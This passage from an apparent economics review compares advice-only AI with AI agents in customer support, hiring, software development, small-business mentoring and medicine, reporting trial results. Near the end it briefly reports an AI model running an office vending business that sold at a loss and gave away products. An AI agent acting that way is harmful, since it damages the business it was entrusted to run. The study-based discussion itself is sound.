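IKEA's largest franchisee, Ingka Group, instead retrained 8,500 call-centre employees to advise customers on interior design as a chatbot took over some of their work. By 2023 the chatbot had answered about 47% of enquiries, or 3.2 million conversations, and saved nearly €13 million, about €4 per conversation, according to PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* (2026). Ingka's remote sales channel brought in €1.3 billion in the 2022 financial year. These figures don't show how much of that revenue depended on the chatbot, and many of the customers might have bought the furniture anyway.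 But even a small increase in sales could be worth more than the €13 million, so the value of automating a conversation may depend mainly on what the employee does with the freed time.

### AI that conducts job interviews

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied an arrangement that is nearly the reverse of advice-only AI. An AI voice agent interviewed job applicants, and human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire.

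The experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, and covered 48 postings for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible, and these applicants were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the main comparison covers the 53,660 applicants who were not offered a choice.

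Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by humans. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to start and still be there after 30 days, according to the 2025 abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The later version gives 18% for both starts and 30-day retention. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. These percentages compare all applicants in each group, including those who never got an offer. Because starts and 30-day retention rose by nearly the same amount, people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as those who started after a human one. Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

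They think the AI did better because it was more consistent. Human interviewers vary in what they ask, which makes it harder for whoever reads the results to compare applicants. The AI kept to a more regular structure while still responding to what each applicant said, and its interviews contained more information relevant to hiring. The transcripts show only a correlation, so they don't prove that consistency caused the extra hires.

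The result gives some support to Gwern's second argument, that an AI that chooses what data to collect can learn more than one limited to what people give it. An AI that only gave advice could have suggested questions to recruiters, but they might have ignored them, as the support staff in Brynjolfsson's study ignored most of the suggestions they got. The AI avoided this problem by asking the questions itself. However, the experiment had no group in which human interviewers followed AI advice, so it can't show how much of the improvement advice alone would have achieved.

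Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. The longer reviews offset some of the interviewing time saved, especially where reviews were already long. If a recruiter used to spend 20 minutes on an interview and 5 on the review, AI interviews would cut the total from 25 minutes to 10, and the recruiter could assess 2.5 times as many applicants. If the review used to take 15 minutes, the total would fall only from 35 minutes to 30, and the recruiter could assess 1.17 times as many.

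### Was execution the limit?

In the American support company, execution was probably a small part of the problem. Suggested replies took little effort to send, and the gain varied with how much employees already knew and how often they followed the advice. Alibaba's trials give better evidence that human execution caps the value of advice, because the AI agent saved more time than the AI adviser. The interview experiment is harder to classify because its benefit came from better hiring decisions, as in claim (b), but required an AI that acted.

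The sizes of these gains shouldn't be compared directly, because a stronger result for one system might reflect an easier task or a better model. A technical support chat at the American company lasted about 40 minutes, while a chat on Taobao lasted less than eight. The workers in Alibaba's first trial were all fairly new, and the adviser dealt with refunds and returns, whereas most of the chats the agent finished alone were about payments. The AI systems also came from different years. The American company used one based on GPT-3, Alibaba's adviser used the company's own Qwen models in early 2024, and Jabarian and Henkel registered their plan for the interview experiment in March 2025.

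Newer models would probably widen the gap in labor costs between an adviser and an agent in customer support. A better adviser on Taobao could save little more time on diagnosis, which already took only 36 seconds, but a better agent could take on more than 6% of chats and hand fewer of them back. Taobao received about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chats alone, enough to make removing the person worthwhile. It is less clear that customers would benefit, since neither system reduced the number who had to come back.

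A fair test would randomly assign customer chats to a person working alone, a person with suggestions from an AI, or that AI acting alone. All three would need the same authority to grant refunds. Researchers would have to measure staff time per problem that stayed solved, including supervision and repairing failed chats.

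## Software development

Programmers have used both AI that only gives advice and AI that carries out the work on a large scale. Their first AI tools suggested code, which a person accepted or ignored. Newer ones write the code, run it and submit it. Programming therefore shows how much firms gain when people no longer type the code, and which step limits their gains next.

Programmers keep a project's code in a *repository* and save related changes together as a *commit*. When a piece of work is ready, they open a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review it. If the reviewers approve, somebody *merges* it into the main code. From time to time the team packages the code as a *release* for users.

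### From suggesting code to submitting it

Early AI coding tools were close to advice-only AI. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first widely used AI coding assistant, and it initially only completed code. The programmer found the right file and began to type, and Copilot suggested a continuation. The programmer then accepted, changed or ignored it, ran the program, fixed any errors and submitted the pull request. Chatbots could write longer passages, but the programmer usually had to paste them into the project.

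A programmer gives an AI agent a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent finds the relevant code, edits several files, runs the tests and corrects its mistakes. An *interactive* agent does this while the programmer watches and approves the changes. An *autonomous* agent works alone on a remote computer and delivers a finished pull request, which a person can merge, reject or send back. People still choose the task and usually review the result.

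In *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work*, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied firms that moved from autocomplete to an agent in Cursor, a code editor that offers both. The agent became Cursor's default mode in February 2025, according to Sacra's *Cursor Shifts to Agentic IDE*. Sarkar compared 24 organisations that used Cursor with eight similar ones that didn't, according to LeadDev, a site for engineering managers. The comparison group should account for anything that affected all software firms at the time. After the agent became the default, firms merged 39% more pull requests, according to Cursor. The share of changes that teams later had to fix or undo did not rise.

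These firms already had AI that suggested code, so most of the 39% increase in merged changes probably comes from letting the AI act. If people's hours and the size of changes stayed the same, that increase means the agent cut the human time spent on each change by 28%.

The comparison group is small, at eight firms, and firms that chose Cursor may have been keener on AI in other ways. The 39% average also includes many people who hardly used the agent. In March 2025, Cursor counted about 2.5 times as many autocomplete users as agent users. By early 2026, the agent had twice as many users as autocomplete. The gain for programmers who switched to the agent may therefore have been larger than the average.

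### From code to releases

A merged pull request is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work beyond that stage for more than 100,000 developers, using public GitHub records and Microsoft's confidential data on who used which tool. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who was about as active on the same date one year earlier. Comparing adopters with people from the same year would have been less reliable, because many of those people were probably using AI privately.

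The first two columns of figures show how much each developer's output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is a theoretical limit, explained below.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Limit if AI only supplies more code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | No limit |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +59% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +20% |
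| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +9% |

Autonomous agents added another 34% to commits. The headline figures, which add up the effects of all three kinds of tool, are a 180% rise in commits and only a 30% rise in releases. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents because they could not publish releases. But the gap is similar for interactive agents alone, which raised commits by 109% and releases by 20%.

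These figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, so an occasional contributor counts as much as a prolific one. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Total output therefore grew by less than these averages. The effect on releases also depended heavily on the tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised releases by 29%, while GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex had no clear effect.

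People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer, Musolff and Yang checked for this with two products that don't use AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro had no lasting rise in commits, while commits rose 23% among people who began to use Docker, a tool for packaging software. Busy periods might therefore explain some of the 109%, but not most of it.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much work the tools left untouched. Assume that commits measure the speed of coding, that all other work takes as long as before and that releases stay the same size. If coding becomes f times as fast and the whole process S times as fast, the share of the original work that was coding is

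$$p=\frac{1-1/S}{1-1/f}$$

With f = 2.8 and S = 1.3, p is 36%, so 64% of the work did not speed up. Calculated separately, p is 35% for autocomplete and 32% for interactive agents. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code take 25–35% of the development cycle. The similar figures give the result some support, but the assumptions are crude. For example, if AI made each release bigger, the process sped up by more than 1.3 times, and the share of work that did not speed up is below 64%.

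Faster coding led to more releases with both kinds of tool, so coding was a real constraint on output, though apparently a smaller one than the rest of the process. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* argues, by contrast, that delays always came from product decisions, design reviews, testing, legal compliance and release procedures.

The last column of the table helps separate faster coding from other kinds of help. Demirer, Musolff and Yang treat the six rows as stages of production. Each stage after the first combines the previous stage's output with new human effort, such as reviewing a change or preparing a release. They model each combination with the weak-link formula and fit it to the autocomplete results, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For small changes, a 1% rise in one stage's output raises the next stage's output by about 0.75%.

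The limits in the table come from putting an unlimited supply of code into this formula. If human effort after coding stayed the same, releases could rise by only about 9%. Autocomplete had already reached roughly that level, so a better version would have added little. Some of its results are slightly above the limit because the formula doesn't fit the data perfectly. Interactive agents went well beyond the limit at every stage, so they must also have reduced the work after coding.

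This is good evidence for claim (a), that human steps cap the gains from better advice. But it rests on only five fitted points and assumes that every stage has the same elasticity. The autocomplete users also had a 2022 model, while the agents ran on 2025 models. A newer model that only gave advice could have helped with later stages too, for example by explaining why a test failed. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025, so model quality matters as well as the ability to act.

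### When reviewers can't keep up

The best evidence on code review comes from a mid-sized business software firm whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the firm's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The engineers used Cursor at first and later mostly Claude Code, with no limit on spending.

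Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 2.09 times. One estimate of AI's contribution compares each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. By this method, AI raised output by about 46%. The initial increase was only about 12%, and the rest came as developers used the tools more.

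The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the growth in early 2026 to general trends. The developers don't seem to have simply gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

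Review could not expand as fast. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times. The company dealt with the difference mainly by having people review less:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

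Combined with the growth in volume, these shares mean that roughly nine times as many pull requests got no human review, while only about 1.7 times as many got a written comment from a person. If the company had kept the share with human comments at 39%, and reviewers had written no more comments than they did, total pull requests could have grown to only about 1.7 times their earlier number instead of 3.1 times. Output per developer could have risen by about 13% instead of 109%. This calculation is rough, since reviewers might have worked harder under such a rule, but it suggests that relaxing review was essential to reaching the target.

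Relaxing review did not cause a visible collapse in quality. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain after a year, so the company kept its output up partly by accepting a risk that nobody has measured. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, even after adjusting for size.

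The results probably show what is possible in favourable conditions. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12%, and not clearly different from zero, in older ones. Other evidence suggests agents help less with complex, established code. In a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI.

Review has also loosened somewhat in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories that belong to AI developers and other large organisations. It found that about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a human review, and that the rate for those with AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so it may come from a few people who submit many pull requests. *On Autopilot?*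 (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. Newcomers' changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

Some of this extra reviewing replaces checking that used to happen earlier. A programmer who accepts suggestions one at a time reads each one before adding it to the program. When an agent writes the code, nobody may read it until the pull request arrives. The agent therefore removes typing but moves some of the checking to someone else, who may know less about the task.

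AI can help with code review by only giving advice, commenting on a change and leaving the decision to a person. By 2026, most of the company's pull requests got some automated review. Late in the study, the company went beyond advice and let software approve some changes automatically.

### Sharing one check among several steps

An agent can also save checking time, because people can check several steps at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this by treating a job as a fixed sequence of steps. If AI does a single step, a person has to write the request and check the result, repeating both until an attempt succeeds. If each attempt takes t minutes of human time and succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q.

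AI can also do several neighbouring steps in a row and pass each result straight to the next. The person then checks only the final result. For such a *chain* of k steps, the expected human time is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_k}$$

where t is the time for one request and check at the last step. The probabilities multiply, as in O-ring production. The person saves k−1 checks but has to repeat the whole chain if anything goes wrong.

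Suppose that fixing a bug takes five steps, each of which takes a programmer an hour by hand:

1. Decide which bug to fix.
2. Find the code that causes it.
3. Write the fix.
4. Test the fix.
5. Approve and release it.

A person does the first and last steps in every case. AI can help with the middle three. Each attempt at one of these succeeds 90% of the time and takes the programmer 15 minutes to request and check. With advice-only AI, the programmer also spends 10 minutes per attempt copying code in and out of the conversation and running it. All these figures are invented.

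| How the three middle steps happen | Human minutes on those steps | Human minutes in total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 180 | 300 | 1.0 |
| Advice-only AI | 83 | 203 | 1.5 |
| AI acts, person checks every step | 50 | 170 | 1.8 |
| AI acts, person checks once at the end | 21 | 141 | 2.1 |

Advice-only AI saves 97 minutes compared with working by hand, and the agent with a single check saves a further 63. Of those 63 minutes, 33 come from the programmer no longer copying and running things, and 29 come from fewer requests and checks (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). So almost half of the further saving doesn't depend on how fast people can type.

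An advice-only AI loses this benefit because a person has to act between the steps. If the programmer pastes in all the relevant code, the AI can still find the fault and write the fix in one answer, so the programmer checks both at once. But it can't run a test, see it fail and try again. A ban on action should therefore reduce AI's economic value most in work where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

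The model also explains why a firm might give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose the programmer could write the fix in 10 minutes, while the agent needs 17 on average for that step alone. If the programmer writes it, the agent needs separate requests and checks for the steps before and after it, which brings the total to 43 minutes, compared with 21 if the agent does all three steps.

Chains work badly when the AI is unreliable. If each step succeeds only half the time, checking every step takes 90 minutes and checking once at the end takes 120. The two methods take equally long when each step succeeds 58% of the time. Above that rate, the single check is faster, which is why adoption also comes in jumps in this model.

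The most doubtful assumption is that a long chain takes no longer to check than a short one. Liang instead assumes that checking time grows with the size of the task. In the example, the final check takes 15 minutes. If it took more than about 36, the chain would lose its advantage over checking each step separately. Reviewers at the software company spent longer on AI-written changes, but nobody compared this with checking each step separately. The model also doesn't account for the fact that checks can miss mistakes.

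Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested some of the model's predictions with data on the tasks in many occupations and on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Steps done by AI tended to be next to each other, and AI was more likely to do the same kind of step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring steps. These results fit the model, but the researchers used GPT to put each occupation's tasks in order, and neighbouring steps may simply be similar in ways that suit AI.

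### Finding users

Software that reaches the market still needs someone to use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang counted new products in four online stores up to spring 2026. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New Android apps recovered modestly after a long decline, and the number of new products on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little.

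Although more products were released, the total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. On the iPhone, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The extra apps may have been worse, or people may only have time to discover and use a limited number of apps, however good they are, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

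Demirer, Musolff and Yang also take the rising share of unpopular apps as evidence that consumers aren't finding apps that suit them better, which seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still reach that level. People who switched from an app they liked less would also benefit, but total usage would not measure that gain. Three months is also a short time for a new app to attract users.

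Much of the software that businesses pay for isn't in app stores. A company that builds a tool for its own accountants already knows who will use it, so the extra code is less likely to go unused. None of the studies measured how much more money firms earned from software they produced with AI's help.

For consumer apps, knowing what to build may be worth more than building faster. Suppose a developer releases ten apps a year and 14% of them, or 1.4 apps, get at least ten ratings. Releasing 20% more apps at the same success rate would raise this to 1.7. Advice about what people want would raise it to 2.1, with no extra releases, if it restored the earlier success rate of 21%. These studies don't show whether AI can give such advice, but giving it would not require permission to write or submit code.

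## Advice to factories and small businesses

Running a business is more open-ended than answering a support chat or fixing a bug. The owner has to decide which problem to tackle, choose a remedy, and get staff, suppliers and customers to go along with it. Economists have tested the value of outside advice on such decisions in two field experiments. In India, consultants gave textile factories a diagnosis and spent several months helping some of them act on it. In Kenya, small business owners got an AI adviser and had to do everything else themselves.

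### Consultants in Indian textile factories

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues studied 20 plants at 17 large Indian textile firms in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). Consultants first spent a month on each plant, free of charge. This took about 15 days of consulting time per plant, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. They set up regular measurements of output, quality, inventory and energy use, analysed how managers ran the plant and recommended changes. The six control plants got no further help. At the other 14, the consultants stayed four more months and helped the staff introduce the new practices, such as keeping the factory floor tidy.

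The experiment covered 38 management practices. The treated plants used roughly a quarter of them at the start and raised that share by about 38 percentage points. The control plants raised theirs by about 12 points. The extra help increased productivity by 17% in the first year by improving quality and efficiency and reducing inventories. Within three years, the treated firms had also opened more plants.

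The 17% is the gain from diagnosis plus help over diagnosis alone. Every plant in the comparison got the diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't directly show what the diagnosis itself contributed, but the adoption figures allow a rough guess. If productivity rises in proportion to the number of practices adopted, the treated plants' extra 26 points of adoption produced the 17%, and the control plants' 12 points would have produced about 8%. Advice alone would then account for about a third of the total gain. This assumes that the control plants would have adopted nothing without the diagnosis. The share could be larger if owners began with the most profitable practices, or smaller if they began with the easiest.

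The other two-thirds can't be treated as the value of execution. The consultants didn't run the plants, and the factories' own managers and workers still had to record the defects and count the stock. Over four months with a plant, the consultants must also have explained a lot more, tailoring it to whatever had gone wrong that week. Managers may also have acted because they knew somebody would come back to check. The design combines all of this, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from more advice, better take-up or practical help.

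An advice-only AI could therefore have supplied some of what the treated plants got. A manager could ask it every day how to organise a defect log, but it wouldn't detect that nobody was filling in the log. Even the diagnosis involved more than advice, because the consultants visited the plants and collected their own data. An AI confined to a conversation has only the information the owner gives it, which mattered in Kenya.

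Bloom and colleagues conclude that the owners hadn't already adopted these profitable practices mainly because they lacked information. According to NBER's summary, *Does Management Matter?*, firms often didn't know that the practices existed or didn't see how they could improve performance. But lack of information doesn't easily explain why the control plants ignored most of the detailed recommendations they got. The most likely explanation is that a month of diagnosis tells owners that a practice exists but doesn't convince them that it will be profitable in their own factory. If so, the control plants' problem was mostly take-up, and a more persuasive adviser might have done better without doing any of the work.

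Bloom and colleagues also found that competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business, apparently because the better ones lacked the managerial time to expand, a limit that advice would not easily remove. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Two of the most common reasons were that managers had left and that directors lacked time.

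But the treated plants were still far ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, though few had spread to other firms in the study. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business support, firms that got the full package had 26.7% more looms per employee than those that got only the diagnosis. This is an imperfect measure of productivity because it counts machines, not cloth. The firms that got the full package were also more likely to use consultants and had better practices in areas the programme hadn't covered, such as marketing.

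The Innovation Growth Lab suggests that small improvements after a diagnosis may be less stable than large ones after intensive support. This is tentative because there were only six control plants. Still, the reasons plants dropped practices give some indication of which kind of help would last. An AI adviser could explain to a new manager why the previous one kept a defect log, which would reduce the damage from turnover. It would be less help to a director who had no time to make sure people kept the log up to date. An AI agent might be able to check the log instead, but only if the plant recorded its defects on a computer.

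### An AI mentor for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI advice with almost no other support. They recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements and gave 322 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant on WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to business training guides, which hardly any of them seem to have used. The businesses included farms, clothes shops, restaurants and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

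The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. The researchers instructed it to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources and to avoid costly solutions. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a suggestion's number to learn more about it. It could not place an order, post an advertisement or look at the business's accounts.

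Over the next two months, owners reported their revenue and profit in four surveys. The researchers combined these figures into an index and found no clear average effect. They estimated a gain of 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). Based on how much revenue and profit varied in the control group, this is very roughly a 6% gain, with a range from a 7% loss to a 19% gain. The trial doesn't rule out a worthwhile average benefit, since the assistant cost only a few dollars per person and a 5% increase in the average owner's profit would be worth about $8 a month.

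The average also combined opposite results for stronger and weaker businesses. The researchers had decided in advance to compare owners above and below the median of earlier performance. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports that the AI made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger ones "may have benefited" by over 15%. The loss is better established than the gain. If the AI had no effect, chance would produce a loss that large less than 1% of the time, but a gain that large about 7% of the time.

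This is the reverse of what happened in customer support, where the least skilled employees gained the most. But those employees got a suggested reply to a particular customer, while a Kenyan owner got about two dozen suggestions during the trial and had to work out which suited the business.

More than a third of the owners in both groups already used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, according to Otis and colleagues' appendix. The control group therefore had some access to AI advice too, which could have hidden part of the assistant's benefit, but the assistant's effect did not clearly differ between owners who used ChatGPT frequently and those who didn't. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2026), a later article by the same researchers, contradicts the appendix, reporting that 80% of the owners had never used generative AI.

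### Which advice the owners followed

Otis and colleagues had the full text of the conversations, and they asked owners in both groups to describe the changes they had made to their businesses. The weaker and stronger owners used the assistant in much the same way but made different changes afterward:

| | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the AI (median) | 9 | 8 |
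| Suggestions received (median) | 15 | 15 |
| Owners who mentioned the AI when describing changes, compared with control | No clear difference | Up 10 points |
| Owners who mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with control | Up 12 points | No clear difference |
| Revenue and profit, compared with control | Down nearly 10% | Perhaps up over 15% |

Weak and strong businesses also had similar conversations with the AI. The researchers trained a program to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was weak or strong, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. It did no better with the AI's answers. Owners weren't ignoring the advice either. A word that appeared in the AI's answers to an owner was more likely to appear in that owner's account of changes, even after the researchers controlled for the words in the owner's questions.

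The study concludes that stronger and weaker business owners chose different suggestions. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café, another found a way to get power during blackouts, and a car-wash owner brought in a detergent that customers wanted. Weaker owners were more likely to cut prices or advertise, which lowers profit if sales don't rise enough to make up for it.

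There are two reasons to doubt that discounts and advertising explain most of the loss. First, 41% of the weaker owners in the control group mentioned them, compared with 55% of the stronger ones. The AI raised the weaker owners' figure to about 53%, which by this crude measure made them more like the successful owners. Second, if the whole loss of nearly 10% came from the extra 12 owners in every 100 who turned to discounts or advertising, each of them would have lost about 80% of their revenue and profit, which seems unlikely. Some of the other owners may have cut prices more than they otherwise would have, and short survey answers miss a lot, but something else probably went wrong too.

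In their February 2024 draft, the researchers attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems, but in later versions they found no meaningful difference in what the two groups asked. The evidence on why the effects differed is exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the difference itself.

### Judgment, means or bad advice

Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to judgment, meaning the ability to tell good advice from bad. This is the most natural reading of their data, because the weaker owners acted on the AI's suggestions and lost money. If they had been able to tell which suggestions would fail, they would at worst have ignored them all and ended up where they were before.

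But much of what the researchers call judgment is information in the sense used so far. Suppose a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. If it cuts the price by 10%, its profit per item halves, and it has to sell twice as many to earn the same. A bakery whose bread costs 40 shillings to make and sells for 100 would need to sell only 20% more after the same cut. Whether a discount makes sense depends on the margin and on how customers respond, and an adviser that asked about both could help the owner work it out. Judgment in the narrower sense would be deciding whether to risk a discount when the rent is due.

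Poor advice is therefore a serious alternative explanation. In a conversation reproduced in the appendix, a milk seller told the AI that his supplier had raised its price, that he had done the same and that some customers had left. The AI's suggestions for keeping customers included bulk discounts and an occasional "buy one get one free" offer. A seller who took the second suggestion literally would lose money on each of those sales unless milk cost him half its retail price or less, and the AI never asked about his costs.

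The stronger owners may have gained from similar advice, and they may also have improved it by challenging it. In another conversation, the owner of a fast food stall, one of the stronger businesses, objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make than his customers could pay. The AI proposed cheaper versions, such as smaller portions and dishes made from inexpensive local ingredients. These two conversations show what can happen, but the researchers selected them, so they don't show how common either was.

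It is harder to test whether owners lacked the means to follow the advice. If they couldn't afford to carry it out, we would expect it to have no effect, not to make them poorer. But a shortage of money or contacts might still have influenced what they chose, because a new product needs a supplier and some capital, while cutting a price takes only seconds. The milk seller tried selling cheese and yoghurt, but he couldn't find a reliable supplier and customers didn't like the new products. A richer or better-connected owner might have made the same idea work. David Holtz, one of the researchers, mentions both problems in an interview with Columbia Business School, which describes the difference as the ability to recognise useful advice and the knowledge to act on it.

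A simple inability to execute fits worst of the three explanations, because the weaker owners did make changes. The experiment can't separate the other two, because a bad choice requires both a bad suggestion and an owner who accepts it. A trial could separate them by giving some owners an adviser that uses their accounts to rank its suggestions, and giving others the original assistant plus money or practical help.

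Letting the AI act would not have solved the weaker owners' problem if the AI couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones either. It might have contacted suppliers for the milk seller, but it might also have given away his milk. The researchers mention that when Anthropic let its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small vending business in the company's office, the model sold items at a loss and gave away products. That model dates from early 2025, so the case is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a shop in late 2026, but it does show why execution adds value only when the choice is good.

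GPT-4 is older still, and the assistant had only short instructions. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that a better model or more training for the owners might increase the gains and reduce or reverse the losses. A newer model might notice that a discount would wipe out a milk seller's margin, but nobody has published a repeat of the Kenyan experiment using a newer model. Anderson and colleagues have registered a similar trial with a customised language model, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (2026). It runs until November 2026 and will measure business practices as well as sales and profits, so it should show whether owners who get AI advice fail to change what they do or change it without earning more. Holtz says there is some evidence that human coaches can make AI advice more useful to those who struggle with it, which would fit the results from the Indian factories.

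## Medical advice to doctors and patients

The Kenyan AI mentor made weaker businesses poorer, and the cause could have been its advice or the owners' choices. Medical researchers can separate the two more easily because experts can judge both what an AI recommended and what people did in response. Medical advice helps only if someone gives the AI the relevant facts, the AI reaches the right conclusion, the doctor or patient accepts it, and someone carries out the treatment. In most studies of conversational AI, much of the value is lost before the treatment step.

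### Doctors with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 American doctors in late 2023. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps, such as tests. All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

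The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the same cases directly to GPT-4, its median score was 92%. Nobody had to treat a patient, so a shortage of labor can't explain why doctors using GPT-4 scored so much lower than GPT-4 did alone.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the instructions mattered. They had refined their own instructions to GPT-4, while the doctors had to write theirs from scratch. The doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, points out that the trial didn't test these explanations. GPT-4's score of 92% also overstates what it could have done alone in a clinic, because clinicians had already questioned the patients, ordered the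 first tests and summarised the results.

Doctors have gained more in some later trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored roughly 6 percentage points higher than those without it. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through the diagnosis with the doctor. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), recent work suggests that collaborative designs and training in using AI may bring larger benefits than access to a chatbot alone. If so, part of the gap in the first trial came from how the doctors and the AI exchanged information, which developers can change without letting the AI act.

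### Patients with a chatbot

Members of the public used even less of the AI's medical knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario, such as a sudden, severe headache during a night out. Participants chose one of five options, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

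The participants with AI were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. But the models did very well when the researchers gave them the full scenarios:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| AI reads the whole scenario | 95% |
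| AI mentions the condition while talking to a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participant names the condition afterward | Less than 34.5% |

So about 26 percentage points disappeared before the AI had suggested a relevant condition, and at least another 34 disappeared afterward.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the AI could usefully say.

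The models also made mistakes. One gave a participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the AI told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants struggled to recognise the right condition even when the AI mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants named afterward, 39% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the AI's suggestions at random.

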